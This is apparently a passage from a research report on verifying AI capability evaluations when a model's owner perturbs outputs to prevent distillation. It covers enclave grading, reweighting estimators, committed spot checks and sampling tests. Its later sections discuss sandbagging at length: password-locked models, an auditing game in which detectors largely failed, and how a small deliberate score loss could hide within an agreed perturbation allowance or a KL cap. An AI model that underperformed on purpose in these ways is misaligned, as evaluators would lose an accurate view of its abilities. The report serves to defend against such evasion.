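Long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are the most obvious concern because of the compounding described above. The model also reads the results of its own actions. If perturbation leads it to open the wrong file, that file's contents enter its context, and every later step depends on them.

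Code has less room for harmless variation than prose. Renaming a variable breaks a program unless every use is renamed. But a model is usually very confident about the next token in the middle of a command, so ADS has little influence there. Jiang's paraphrasing results show that code is fragile when another model rewrites it, but not that perturbation during sampling would be equally damaging.

A perturbed model can lose points on tests that demand an exact format even when its reasoning is sound. Javaheri and colleagues print a strongly perturbed reply to a problem about the prices of burgers and sodas. The model boxes 150 cents for a burger and 60 for a soda before calculating anything, then makes a mistake, boxes a third answer of 45 cents, and writes out what look like its own instructions. The correct price of a soda is 90 cents, so this reply was wrong in any case, but a grader would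 have trouble even with a correct reply that contained three boxed answers. Javaheri and colleagues scored their student models with a tool that ignores formatting errors, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure mathematical reasoning. A strict parser would count those errors as failures.

When one error can ruin a procedure, the measured effect of perturbation depends heavily on the grading rule. Suppose a test asks for a 20-step laboratory protocol, and perturbation lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 96%. If graders give credit for each correct step, the score falls by two points. If they pass only protocols with no errors, the pass rate falls from 67% to 44%. The second rule is closer to what evaluators want to know, because a protocol with one fatal error doesn't work, but it is also much more sensitive to perturbation. Perturbation can easily introduce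 a wrong quantity, since one number is often as fluent as another.

Perturbation may hurt performance more on hard items than on easy ones, because the model is less sure of its next word on them. MATH is much harder than GSM8K for the teacher used with ADS, but the MATH results above show no sign of this effect, probably because the perturbation there was so weak.

### What a reader of the reasoning loses

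Evaluators read transcripts partly to find out why a model failed. A model that lacks the skill needs no further testing, but one that misread the instructions or ran out of time might succeed with a better prompt. Perturbation adds another possible cause, which evaluators can't identify from the transcripts. In the running example, a four-point bias would raise the number of failed attempts from 2,400 to 2,600, so the perturbation would have caused at least 200 of them.

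Perturbation can also lower the score indirectly, by making elicitation worse. Evaluators usually improve their prompts and tools by studying failed attempts. If the transcripts are perturbed, they will spend some of their effort fixing problems that the clean model doesn't have. They may also miss a real weakness in their own set-up because they blame the perturbation. The measured ability then falls further below what the clean model could do with a well-designed test. None of the experiments on teacher accuracy would detect this, since they used fixed prompts.

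Readers also look for cheating, as CAISI's review system does. One warning sign is an answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning above it, because the model may have found the answer somewhere or remembered it. Dao and colleagues audited 50 ADS traces and found eight whose final answer didn't follow from the reasoning shown. For CALA, they found five. The audit didn't include the unaltered teacher, so some of these mismatches may be the model's normal mistakes.

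If perturbation produced mismatches at even half that rate, a reader of the 5,000 transcripts would find several hundred that looked suspicious only because of the perturbation. The reader would have to investigate them all or stop treating a mismatch as a warning. Dao and colleagues also point out that their audit checked only whether the visible steps were correct, complete and consistent with the answer. It couldn't establish whether those steps matched the computation that produced the answer, which is often what a safety evaluator most wants to know.

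## Can the score come from clean outputs while only altered text is released?

If the owner alters the transcripts only after the grader has scored the clean ones, perturbation doesn't bias the score, but the evaluator can't check the score against the altered text. Other methods grade the altered text and either correct the score afterwards or look for alterations that leave the grade unchanged.

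### Grading clean transcripts inside the enclave

In the running example, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Both parties approve the grading code and the altering code, and check the enclave's attestation.
2. The clean model makes ten attempts at each of the 500 items, and the grader scores all 5,000 transcripts.
3. The altering program makes a changed copy of each transcript.
4. The enclave sends out the signed score, 52%, and the changed copies.

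Scoring clean outputs and releasing only altered text suits methods that rewrite a finished transcript. ADS changes words while the model is writing, so an owner using it would have to run the model a second time to produce text for release. The evaluator would then read different attempts from the ones the grader scored. If the clean model solved every item 52% of the time and the altered model 48%, a clean attempt and an altered attempt at the same item would get different grades about half the time by chance. Those mismatches would not be evidence of how good the grading was.

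Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of the grading part, but it was slow because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU. A compressed Llama model with eight billion parameters generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, the five million tokens of the running example would take 31 days instead of seven hours. They report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that ratio matches their price for the same kind of processor without an enclave. Their enclave price is $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12 for the GPU, or about 48 times as much.

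They guessed that GPUs with enclave support could cut the overhead to about five times, and later measurements show much less. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one H100 with and without protection. The larger model's output fell from 994 tokens per second to 820, so five million tokens would take about 1 hour 42 minutes instead of 1 hour 24. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from Confidential.ai, a vendor of the technology, reports a loss of only 1 to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with standard software. Rewriting the transcripts would probably add more computation than the enclave, since a rewriter as large as the model itself roughly doubles the total.

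Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was people, who had to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. A program that alters the outputs would give them more code to review.

### Trusting the grader

An evaluator that can't check the grades against the text has to trust the grader, but it can at least write the grading code itself and test it beforehand. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, each party may upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other side to practise on. An evaluator could use the mock model to check whether its grader fails to parse some answers. However, the real model may format its answers differently, and the evaluator would never see the replies that the grader misread.

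Some tests need a language model as the judge, because no simple program can mark answers such as laboratory plans. The parties then have to agree on the judge, its version and its instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes enclaves for scoring grant applications, describes a Microsoft service that already attests to such details. The service's public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. If the judge were an open model, the evaluator could run the same version on its own transcripts to learn what mistakes the judge makes.

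A language model inside the enclave could also do some of the reading. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system in which a model reads one party's private text and answers another party's questions about it. They trained the model to resist repeating sensitive passages, and a separate monitor checks each answer and paraphrases any that reveal sensitive information. Each party also gets an attestation of what the system did with its data. They report almost no leakage, but they tested models of seven to nine billion parameters on tasks such as answering questions about documents, not on AI evaluations.

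An evaluator could ask such a reader whether the model failed each attempt because it misread the task, lacked the skill or ran out of time. If the reader could give only those three answers, its replies for all 5,000 transcripts would contain about one kilobyte of information, far too little to carry the reasoning. Free-form questions would be more useful but riskier, since a rival could ask the reader to describe each step. Either way, the evaluator would be relying on one model's opinion of another's work.

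The protection also depends on the hardware being secure. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that let an attacker run AI workloads without protection while NVIDIA's attestation still appears valid. The attack needs physical access to the machine, so it matters who hosts the enclave. As host, the tested party could run a different grader and forge the attestation, and the evaluating party could try to read the model's weights and clean transcripts. The parties would need a neutral site that both could guard.

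Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But this gives an attacker more chances to steal the data, because one broken enclave is enough to leak it.

### Reweighting altered transcripts

Sometimes there is no clean run to grade, for example because an evaluator collected its transcripts from a public service that perturbs its replies. The owner might still be able to recover the clean score from them. Let C(y) be the probability that the clean model writes transcript y, and R(y) the probability that the altered model writes it. The grade g(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The owner gives each transcript the weight w(y) = C(y) / R(y), and the corrected score for n transcripts is

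Ŝ = (1/n) · Σ w(yⱼ) · g(yⱼ)

In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, the probability of "so" fell from 0.70 to 0.40. Suppose the model answers correctly only when it writes "so". The clean model passes 70% of the time and the altered one 40%. Weighting each of the altered model's passes by 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75 recovers the clean pass rate, since 0.40 × 1.75 = 0.70.

To see that this works in general, take the average of w(y) · g(y) over everything the altered model might write:

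Σ R(y) · ( C(y) / R(y) ) · g(y) = Σ C(y) · g(y)

The right side is the clean model's success rate, so the estimator is unbiased. The cancellation requires R(y) to be above zero for every passing transcript that the clean model could write. Savani and colleagues' sampling rule meets this condition because it multiplies each token's probability by a positive number. Top-p sampling, a common setting, can break the condition. It keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, which was 95% in Allouah and colleagues' work. If the altered model applies this cut after the perturbation, it may rule out a token that the clean model would have used, and weighting can't correct for transcripts that never appear.

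The weights take little computation. Under ADS, the ratio for one token x is exp(−λ · Δ̂(x)) times a constant that depends only on the position, and the sampling program has already calculated both. The weight of a transcript is the product of these ratios over all its tokens.

That product is also why the method fails on long text. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of many small terms, one per token, so it should be roughly normally distributed. Call its variance σ². The weights must average 1, which forces the mean of the logarithm to be −σ²/2. The KL divergence K between the altered and clean distributions is the same mean with its sign reversed, so σ² = 2K. The effective sample size, which is the number of clean transcripts that would give a similarly precise score, is then

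n_eff = n · (average of w)² / (average of w²) = n · exp(−σ²) = n · exp(−2K)

At 0.008 nats per token, the mild setting from the earlier example, a trace of 1,000 tokens has K = 8. The effective sample size is then exp(−16) times the actual size, or about one nine-millionth of it, so all 5,000 transcripts together would be equivalent to 0.0006 of a clean transcript.

A typical transcript in this example has a weight of about 0.0003, but the average is still 1 because a few transcripts have very large weights. Half of the total weight comes from transcripts that the altered model writes about once in 32,000 attempts, each with a weight of about 3,000 or more. A set of 5,000 will usually contain none of them, so the corrected score will usually be far too low, though occasionally one transcript will make it far too high. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n would keep the score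 between 0 and 100%, but a handful of transcripts would then determine it.

The table applies the same formula to shorter texts.

| Altered tokens per reply | KL divergence | Effective share of sample | What 5,000 replies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 nats | 85% | 4,260 |
| 32 | 0.26 nats | 60% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.8 nats | 20% | 1,010 |
| 300 | 2.4 nats | 0.8% | 41 |
| 1,000 | 8 nats | 0.00001% | 0.0006 |

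Reweighting can therefore work on a multiple-choice test where the model answers directly in a few words, or when the owner alters only a short stretch of each reply. A short final answer doesn't help if it follows a long altered trace, because the weight has to cover every altered token that led to the answer. Stronger perturbation shortens the usable length further. At 0.24 nats per token, the divergence in the λ = 0.5 example, ten tokens leave an effective share of 0.8%.

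Reweighting works mainly on short replies, which contain little reasoning worth protecting, so the owner has little need to perturb them. The weights would also help a distiller, since they show which transcripts are most typical of the clean model. A program in an enclave could keep the weights secret and release only the corrected score, but an enclave that can do that can usually run the clean model instead.

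### Running some items both ways

The parties could also measure the bias directly. They run the altered model on the whole test and the clean model on a random subset of m items. For each item i in the subset, let aᵢ be the share of ten clean attempts that pass and ãᵢ the share of ten altered attempts that do. The corrected score is the altered model's score on the whole test minus d̄, the average of dᵢ = ãᵢ − aᵢ over the subset. If the altered model scores 48% and d̄ is −4 points, the corrected score is 52%.

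The precision of the correction depends on how closely the two models agree about which items are hard:

Var(d̄) = [ Var(a) + Var(ã) − 2 · Cov(a, ã) ] / m

The variances measure how much success rates differ from item to item. The covariance is large when items that are hard for one model are also hard for the other, and it then cancels most of that variation. Suppose the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.37 under both models and a correlation of 0.9. With 50 items, the standard error of d̄ is 2.3 points. If the parties tested the two models on different sets of 50 items, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be 7.4 points.

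The corrected score has the same error. A corrected score of 52%, give or take 2.3 points, is within one standard error of the 50% threshold, so it doesn't establish whether the model is above or below it. It's still more precise than scoring the 50 clean items alone, which would give a standard error of about five points. To reduce the correction's error to one point, the parties would need about 270 items, more than half of the test.

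The perturbation may also affect some items much more than others. Suppose it lowers the score by 20 points on 100 hard items and has no effect on the other 400, for an average loss of four points. A random subset of 50 will contain about ten hard items, but it could easily contain five or fifteen, and the measured loss would then be two points or six. The estimate is less precise but still right on average. However, adding four points to the score on the hard items alone will underestimate the clean model's score on them by 16 points.

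The parties can reduce both problems by grouping the items by the altered model's success rate and sampling more heavily from the hard groups, as long as they weight each group by its true size. They shouldn't calibrate on a public test instead, because Dao and colleagues found that the same setting biased different tests by very different amounts. They should choose the subset only after the altered run has finished, because an owner that knew it in advance could perturb those items less, making the correction too small and the final score too low.

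If the enclave can run 50 items cleanly, it can usually run all 500, so this method mostly suits tests whose clean runs are expensive or need close supervision. It would also suit an owner willing to show the evaluator only some clean transcripts. The evaluator would then receive 500 clean transcripts on 50 problems and could check their grading itself.

### Altered text that earns the same grade

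The evaluator could check more if every altered transcript earned the same grade as its original. A program in the enclave would grade each clean transcript, alter it and grade the altered version. If the two grades differed, it would alter the original again. The evaluator could then regrade all 5,000 released transcripts and get exactly 52%.

If an ADS model has to write the altered versions from scratch, the number of attempts depends on the item. When the clean model passes with probability p and the altered model with probability p̃, the program needs on average

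p / p̃ + (1 − p) / (1 − p̃)

altered attempts to match each clean transcript. The answer is about 2 when the rates are 52% and 48%, 2.9 when they are 20% and 10%, and 6 when they are 5% and 1%. Hard items are therefore the most expensive, and if the altered model can never solve an item, the program will never find a match for a clean pass. A rewriter that starts from the clean transcript should need fewer attempts, since most careful rewrites keep the final answer.

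However, a matching grade provides little information about the reasoning. A grader that checks only the answer would have passed most of Ma and colleagues' rewritten GSM8K traces, which contained hardly any reasoning. The parties would therefore need a second rule, such as a minimum readability score from a judge.

Regrading the released text also confirms only that the program kept the original grade, not that the grade was correct. If the grader wrongly fails a correct clean transcript, the program will look for an altered version that fails too. The evaluator will then see a transcript that deserves its failing grade and won't suspect a mistake.

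The procedure also saves the distiller some work. A program that discards altered attempts until one passes makes the same kind of repeat requests that weakened ADS in Libon and colleagues' tests, and for each successful clean transcript, the distiller gets an altered one with a correct answer.

### What item-level grades give away

An evaluator may ask for the grade of every attempt as well as the total, to see which items the model can solve. A rival distilling the model could use those grades to choose which transcripts to keep. On a test with short answers, the grades give away little extra, since the rival wrote the answer key and can grade the released text itself. They matter more when a judge model grades long replies against a rubric. The rival may have no reliable way to tell a good laboratory plan from a bad one, and it could learn which plans are good from 5,000 grades. It could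 also use the grades as examples to train its own judge for reinforcement learning.

Nobody has measured how much grades help a distiller in this situation. Discarding wrong answers hardly helped Libon and colleagues' distiller, but it had only one trace per problem, whereas the running example has ten. Allouah and colleagues' reweighting student gained from favouring useful traces, but it estimated usefulness from its own training, without access to grades.

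The parties could publish grades only for groups of items. With ten groups of 50, the evaluator would learn which topics the model is weak in, but the grades wouldn't label any single transcript. But group averages don't help if the released text has the same grade as the clean text, because anyone who can grade it can work out the labels.

### Opening a few clean transcripts

A neutral reader could check the grading on a small sample of clean transcripts. The sample is informative only if the owner can't change the transcripts after learning which ones the reader will see, and a cryptographic commitment ensures this. The procedure could run as follows:

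1. The enclave adds a random number to each clean transcript and its grade, then publishes a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint. Nobody can recover the text from it, or find a different text with the same hash.
2. Each party contributes a secret number, and the two numbers together determine which transcripts the reader will open. Neither party can control the choice alone.
3. The neutral reader receives those transcripts, their random numbers and their grades, and checks that they match the published hashes.
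4. The reader grades each transcript again, compares it with the altered copy and reports how many were wrong.

The random number matters most for short replies. Without it, anyone could hash a few likely answers, such as "B", and see which one matched.

A reader can catch large errors by checking a small sample of transcripts. Suppose the clean model's correct score is 52% but the reported score is 48%. The grader must then have wrongly failed at least 200 of the 5,000 transcripts, or 4%. A reader who opens s random transcripts finds at least one of these errors with probability 1 − 0.96ˢ, which is 87% for 50 transcripts and 95% for 75. If the reader opens only transcripts that the grader failed, 38 are enough for a 95% chance, because the 200 errors make up 7.7% of the 2,600 reported failures. For a one-point error, the reader would need to open about 145 failed transcripts for the same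 chance.

One error doesn't prove cheating, because honest graders make mistakes too, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how many errors are acceptable. The 38 transcripts contain about 38,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total, so a reader who leaked them all to the rival would do limited harm.

Published systems contain pieces of this procedure. Schnabl and colleagues commit to the model, code, data and total score, but not to the transcripts behind the score. Their system does sign a hash of each prompt and reply when a member of the public later uses the audited model, and a similar signature would work for test transcripts. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a protocol that has judges commit to their scores before learning which model wrote each answer. In its experiments, with seven judging models and 58 questions, scores shifted when the judges knew the author.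 This is a reason to hide the tested model's name from a judge in the enclave too, although the judge might still recognise the model's style.

In Trask and colleagues' design, the enclave's host can turn it off but has no other special privilege. If the clean transcripts existed only in the enclave, a host that feared the result could destroy them this way before the reader saw any. To prevent this, the enclave could send out encrypted copies early and split the keys between the two parties. If a party later refused to hand over its share, the refusal would be open, and the treaty could treat it as a failure.

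### Releasing no text

The evaluator may not need any altered text. The safest release is a total score with no transcripts, perhaps supported by committed spot checks. Allouah and colleagues compared how much a small Llama student learned from questions and final answers alone with how much it learned from traces from three commercial models.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
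| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, nearly all the gain came from the traces. On MATH, the traces added only one to five points to what the student learned from answers, perhaps because the problems were too hard for it. A rival that wrote the test already has the correct answers, so releasing the tested model's final answers would teach it even less than answers taught the student in these experiments.

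Altered text can help the evaluator's staff notice a misleading question or a broken tool, which a total score wouldn't reveal. But it can also mislead them about why an attempt failed, and they can't use it to confirm grades given to the clean outputs. A distiller can also still learn from whatever the alteration didn't remove.

If the evaluator needs to read some transcripts, the parties could release altered ones for 50 of the 500 items and only the total score for the rest. The evaluator's staff could still find many of the faults that recur across the test, and the distiller would have only 50 different problems to learn from.

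## How could an evaluator tell agreed perturbation from sandbagging?

If the grader sees only altered text, the evaluator and the tested party have to agree on how far the perturbation may lower the score. The tested party then has permission to score below its real ability, and under a treaty that puts safeguards on strong models, it also benefits from a low score. It could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being detected as long as the total loss stayed within the agreed limit.

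### What an allowance can hide

In the running example, the treaty requires safeguards at 50%. If the parties allow the perturbation to lower the score by up to three points, three very different owners could report 49%.

| Owner | Clean score | Loss from perturbation | Deliberate loss | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a costly perturbation | 52% | 3 points | 0 | 49% |
| Cheating, with a harmless perturbation | 52% | 0 | 3 points | 49% |
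| Honest, with a weaker model | 49% | 0 | 0 | 49% |

The evaluator could lower the threshold to 47%, so that a cheat gains nothing by deliberately losing three points. But the honest owner of the weaker model would then need safeguards that the treaty never meant that model to need. Lowering the threshold also works only if the total loss is at most three points.

Limiting the perturbation strength λ doesn't ensure that. *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives the accuracy of Savani and colleagues' teacher under ADS with the same proxy.

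| λ | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 43.4% | 54.7% |
| 0.08 | 38.6% | 33.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.11 | 26.5% | 34.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.14 | 17.5% | 32.4% | 44.0% |
| 0.18 | 11.4% | 29.0% | 40.2% |

Capping λ at 0.08 would permit a loss of one point on MATH but 50 points on GSM8K. With no cap, the owner could choose almost any GSM8K score between 11% and 89%. The loss also depends on how the grader collects answers. At λ = 0.11, it is 5.5 points on MATH in this table but 19.8 points in a separate count of correct final answers in 2,470 traces.

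A cap on the KL divergence between the clean and released text wouldn't work either. Suppose the model has a 52% chance on every item, and the sampling software secretly discards some right answers and makes the model try again, just often enough to bring the pass rate down to 49%. The KL divergence this adds is

0.49 · log(0.49 / 0.52) + 0.51 · log(0.51 / 0.48) ≈ 0.0018 nats per transcript

The mild ADS setting from the earlier example comes to 8 nats per transcript, more than 4,000 times as much. Making the model fail every attempt would take only log(1 / 0.48), or 0.73 nats. Any cap loose enough for a useful perturbation would therefore also allow sandbagging of any size. The parties need to limit the loss in points and measure it on the test itself.

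### Can an owner make a model fail selectively?

A model's owner can make it underperform on an evaluation without perturbing its outputs. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with showing that prompts or fine-tuning can make a model do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping its general ability.

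*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers build to study this problem. They train each one on a weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers to prompts that contain a password. The trained model performs like the weak model unless the prompt contains the password, so researchers can use the password to check what it can really do.

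*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, showed that sandbagging models are hard to find. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two were sandbaggers, both made from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Cedar imitated an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on most tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three honest models, one overused double negatives and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

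The rules resembled an agreed allowance. An honest model could score at most five points below the model it came from, and a sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. However, fine-tuning had harmlessly changed the style of the two honest models with odd habits and lowered their hacking scores by about ten points, roughly the minimum gap the rules required of a sandbagger. The red team therefore left those two models out of the hacking test.

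The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy, and gave a 95% chance of sandbagging to an honest model that was a copy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing. Given 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

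Odd text misled the blue team. An automated transcript reader accused the honest model that used double negatives of sandbagging, citing garbled words and impossible arithmetic as evidence. ADS produces plenty of both, so its transcripts could prompt the same false accusation.

Fine-tuning a model on a single correct demonstration of the task was the most effective method. It restored both sandbaggers to at least their full performance, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks during the game. But it also raised an honest model's score on graduate-level science questions by ten points. It raised Oak's hacking score by 36 points, whereas Oak's password raised it by only 13, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much a model was holding back. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that prompting and further training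 easily unlock password-locked models, so success against them may not carry over to a sandbagger that is harder to unlock.

### Other ways to catch a sandbagger

Several newer methods look for sandbagging in a model's answers, and perturbation could make some of them less reliable. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking a model the same question in several wordings, because a model that pretends to lack an ability tends to answer less consistently than one that really lacks it. But ADS alters each reply according to the words before it, so it might make an honest model look inconsistent too.

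In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise the models. A detector trained on clean honest answers and perturbed dishonest ones could likewise learn to recognise the perturbation. Soopal and colleagues report that a text-based detector's score fell from 0.978 to 0.560, where 0.5 is chance, once the sandbagger adapted to it. They also report that probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

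Asking the model directly doesn't help much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly confessed on three of 11 questions about sandbagging, and an 8-billion-parameter one wrongly confessed on six.

Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect faked impairments. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small Llama model gave option E or F 58% of the time. Neither a below-chance score nor a position preference is likely to expose an owner who wants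 their model to score 49% instead of 52%, because the model would need to spoil only about 150 of its 5,000 attempts.

### Fixing the perturbation in advance

If the parties agree on the perturbation before the test, the evaluator doesn't have to guess what it did. In an enclave, the attestation that covers the perturbation code could also cover its settings: λ, the temperature, the number of runs, and fingerprints of the proxy student and the held-out examples. No published evaluation appears to have done this for a perturbation, but the enclave already provides everything it requires.

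The parties would also have to fix the random seed, the number that determines every random choice during sampling. Otherwise, the owner could try many seeds and keep the run with the lowest score. With 5,000 attempts at a fixed set of items, the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points, so the lowest of 20 runs could be about 1.3 points below the average, which is nearly half of a three-point allowance. To prevent this, the parties can draw the seed jointly, as they would to choose transcripts for a neutral reader.

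A fixed seed also means that a neutral party with the weights and code could regenerate a few transcripts and compare them token by token. If the owner had used a different λ, many tokens would differ. Some would differ anyway, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking that a provider ran the model it claims, distinguishes checks that rely on a shared sampling seed from tests that compare distributions of outputs.

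Some perturbations are easier to review than others. Product-of-Experts needs only a single number, γ, and an open proxy model, whose fingerprint anyone can compare with the published one. ADS also needs held-out examples, and an owner who chooses hacking examples will perturb the model most on hacking. Because ADS is meant to work that way, the evaluator couldn't call it cheating even if the hacking score fell more than any other. The adapter in CALA and the retrained last layer in DOGe consist of learned weights that a reviewer can't interpret. An owner could train either to fail on the treaty's subject, and the attestation would still confirm that the approved component ran.

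The same is true of the model's own weights. Attestation can prove which weights ran but not that they contain no password lock.

### Comparing samples

If the model runs on its owner's servers instead of in an enclave, the evaluator has no attestation, but it can test whether the replies come from the agreed distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for customers who buy access to an open model from a hosting company and want to know whether they are getting the real one. It compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted reference and one from the service. For two replies y and y′, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

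MMD = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the service's set) − 2 · (average k between the sets)

Suppose two reference replies match at six of 50 positions on average, two replies from the service match at seven, and a reference reply and a service reply match at five. The MMD is then 6 + 7 − 10 = 3. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To judge whether 3 is large, the tester can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a value at least that high.

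The test compared ten replies of up to 50 tokens from each source for each of 25 prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is the closest of these changes to ADS, since both shift token probabilities. The test was much weaker against a slight reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

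*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported less encouraging results. In its experiments on smaller models, the test detected compression by the provider less than 20% of the time. The same model could also look like two different models when two companies ran it on different software.

A tested party would probably refuse to supply the reference set. If the reference is the clean model, the evaluator needs clean replies, which the perturbation is meant to withhold. If the reference is the model with the agreed perturbation, someone the evaluator trusts must have the weights to run it. A related method, the rank-based uniformity test, requires even more. According to *DiFR*, it typically takes 100 replies per prompt from a reference model that the tester runs itself, plus that model's token probabilities. A neutral enclave could hold the reference model and release only the test result,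 but such an enclave could also run the whole evaluation.

The MMD is also poor at detecting small amounts of cheating. It is the square of a distance, and if the owner spoils only a share s of the replies, that distance is proportional to s, so the MMD is proportional to s². At s = 3%, the MMD is 0.0009 times what it would be if the owner had spoiled every reply. The tester would need roughly 1,100 times as many replies to detect it, or about 280,000 from each source instead of 250.

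Even when the outputs clearly differ, an evaluator can't tell from the difference how many points the perturbation took off the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between pairs of services with the gap in their programming scores, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation.

The test could still help with password locks if the model is already on sale. Gao and colleagues detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts. An enclave could compare the uploaded model's replies, with perturbation off, to replies the evaluator had bought from the public service. A difference could mean that the owner had uploaded a specially trained version, or that the public service perturbs its replies, and the owner would no doubt offer the second explanation.

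### Running the items again with perturbation off

The most direct check is the previous section's clean run inside the enclave. The evaluator can use the clean score, so an owner gains nothing by disguising sandbagging as perturbation.

This check would miss sandbagging built into the weights. Suppose a locked model could score 60% but scores 50% in the clean run and 48% in the perturbed one. The evaluator would find a two-point loss, within the allowance, and might be reassured. To look for the other ten points, it could fine-tune the model on one correct demonstration inside the enclave and run the items again, as Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do. The owner would have to let the evaluator's training code change a copy of the model's weights. Even if the score then rose by ten points, the evaluator couldn't be sure the model had been sandbagging, since an honest model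 gained that much in the auditing game.

### Defences that nobody can see

The traces that ADS produces are easy to recognise. *Hiding in Plain Sight* compares them with clean traces and with those of TARS, which deletes influential sentences after the model has finished writing. The comparison uses MATH, with λ = 0.11 for ADS and up to ten deleted sentences per trace for TARS.

| | Clean | TARS | ADS |
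|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that are mostly junk | 1.0% | 0.7% | 59.5% |
| Share of tokens that are repetition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Correct final answers | 56.0% | 56.0% | 36.3% |
| Language model's rating out of 5 | 4.62 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Perplexity relative to clean text | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.07 |

(A trace counts as junk if one token appears at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats. Perplexity is high when a separate language model finds the text improbable.)

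An evaluator could use the junk to confirm that the owner had applied ADS and to estimate how strongly. But a distiller could also find the junk and remove it from the data. In one test, the distiller asked each question four times, kept the shortest correct reply that wasn't mostly repetition and cut out any remaining repetition. This raised its student's accuracy from 7.9% to 10.5%. A similar attack on TARS kept the longest correct reply and lowered the student's accuracy from 11.9% to 9.0%.

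This supports the idea that a defence is harder to remove when it is harder to see, but the advantage was small. After the best attack on each defence, the student trained on ADS traces still scored slightly worse (11.0%) than the student trained on TARS traces (11.9%). Each figure comes from a single training run of a one-billion-parameter student.

TARS also isn't invisible. By perplexity it was the easier of the two to detect, probably because the deletions leave gaps in the argument. The paper proves an upper limit on how far the edited text can lie from clean text:

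KL ≤ k · m · log(1/γ)

Here k is the number of separate deletions, m is how many earlier tokens influence the next one, and γ is the lowest probability the model gives to any token it could write. If the model could write any of the 151,936 tokens in the Qwen vocabulary, γ would be at most 1/151,936. With ten deletions and m = 100, the limit would be at least 11,900 nats, compared with 8 nats for the mild ADS example. The limit correctly implies that more deletions allow a larger difference, but it is far too loose to show that anyone would fail to notice them.

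Whether an evaluator can detect a hidden defence depends on what they can see. An evaluator who receives only the released text has the same information as the distiller, so they will probably miss any change the distiller misses. But a program inside the enclave has both the original and perturbed versions of every transcript. It can report that the perturbation lowered the score by 1.8 points, or that all 5,000 final answers are unchanged, without revealing which sentences the owner altered, so a distiller would learn almost nothing from the report.

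TARS is easy to check in this way because it never changes the final answer. Perturbing during sampling without telling the evaluator is much harder to excuse. If the perturbation lowers the score, the evaluator can't distinguish it from sandbagging, and a treaty may as well treat it as sandbagging.

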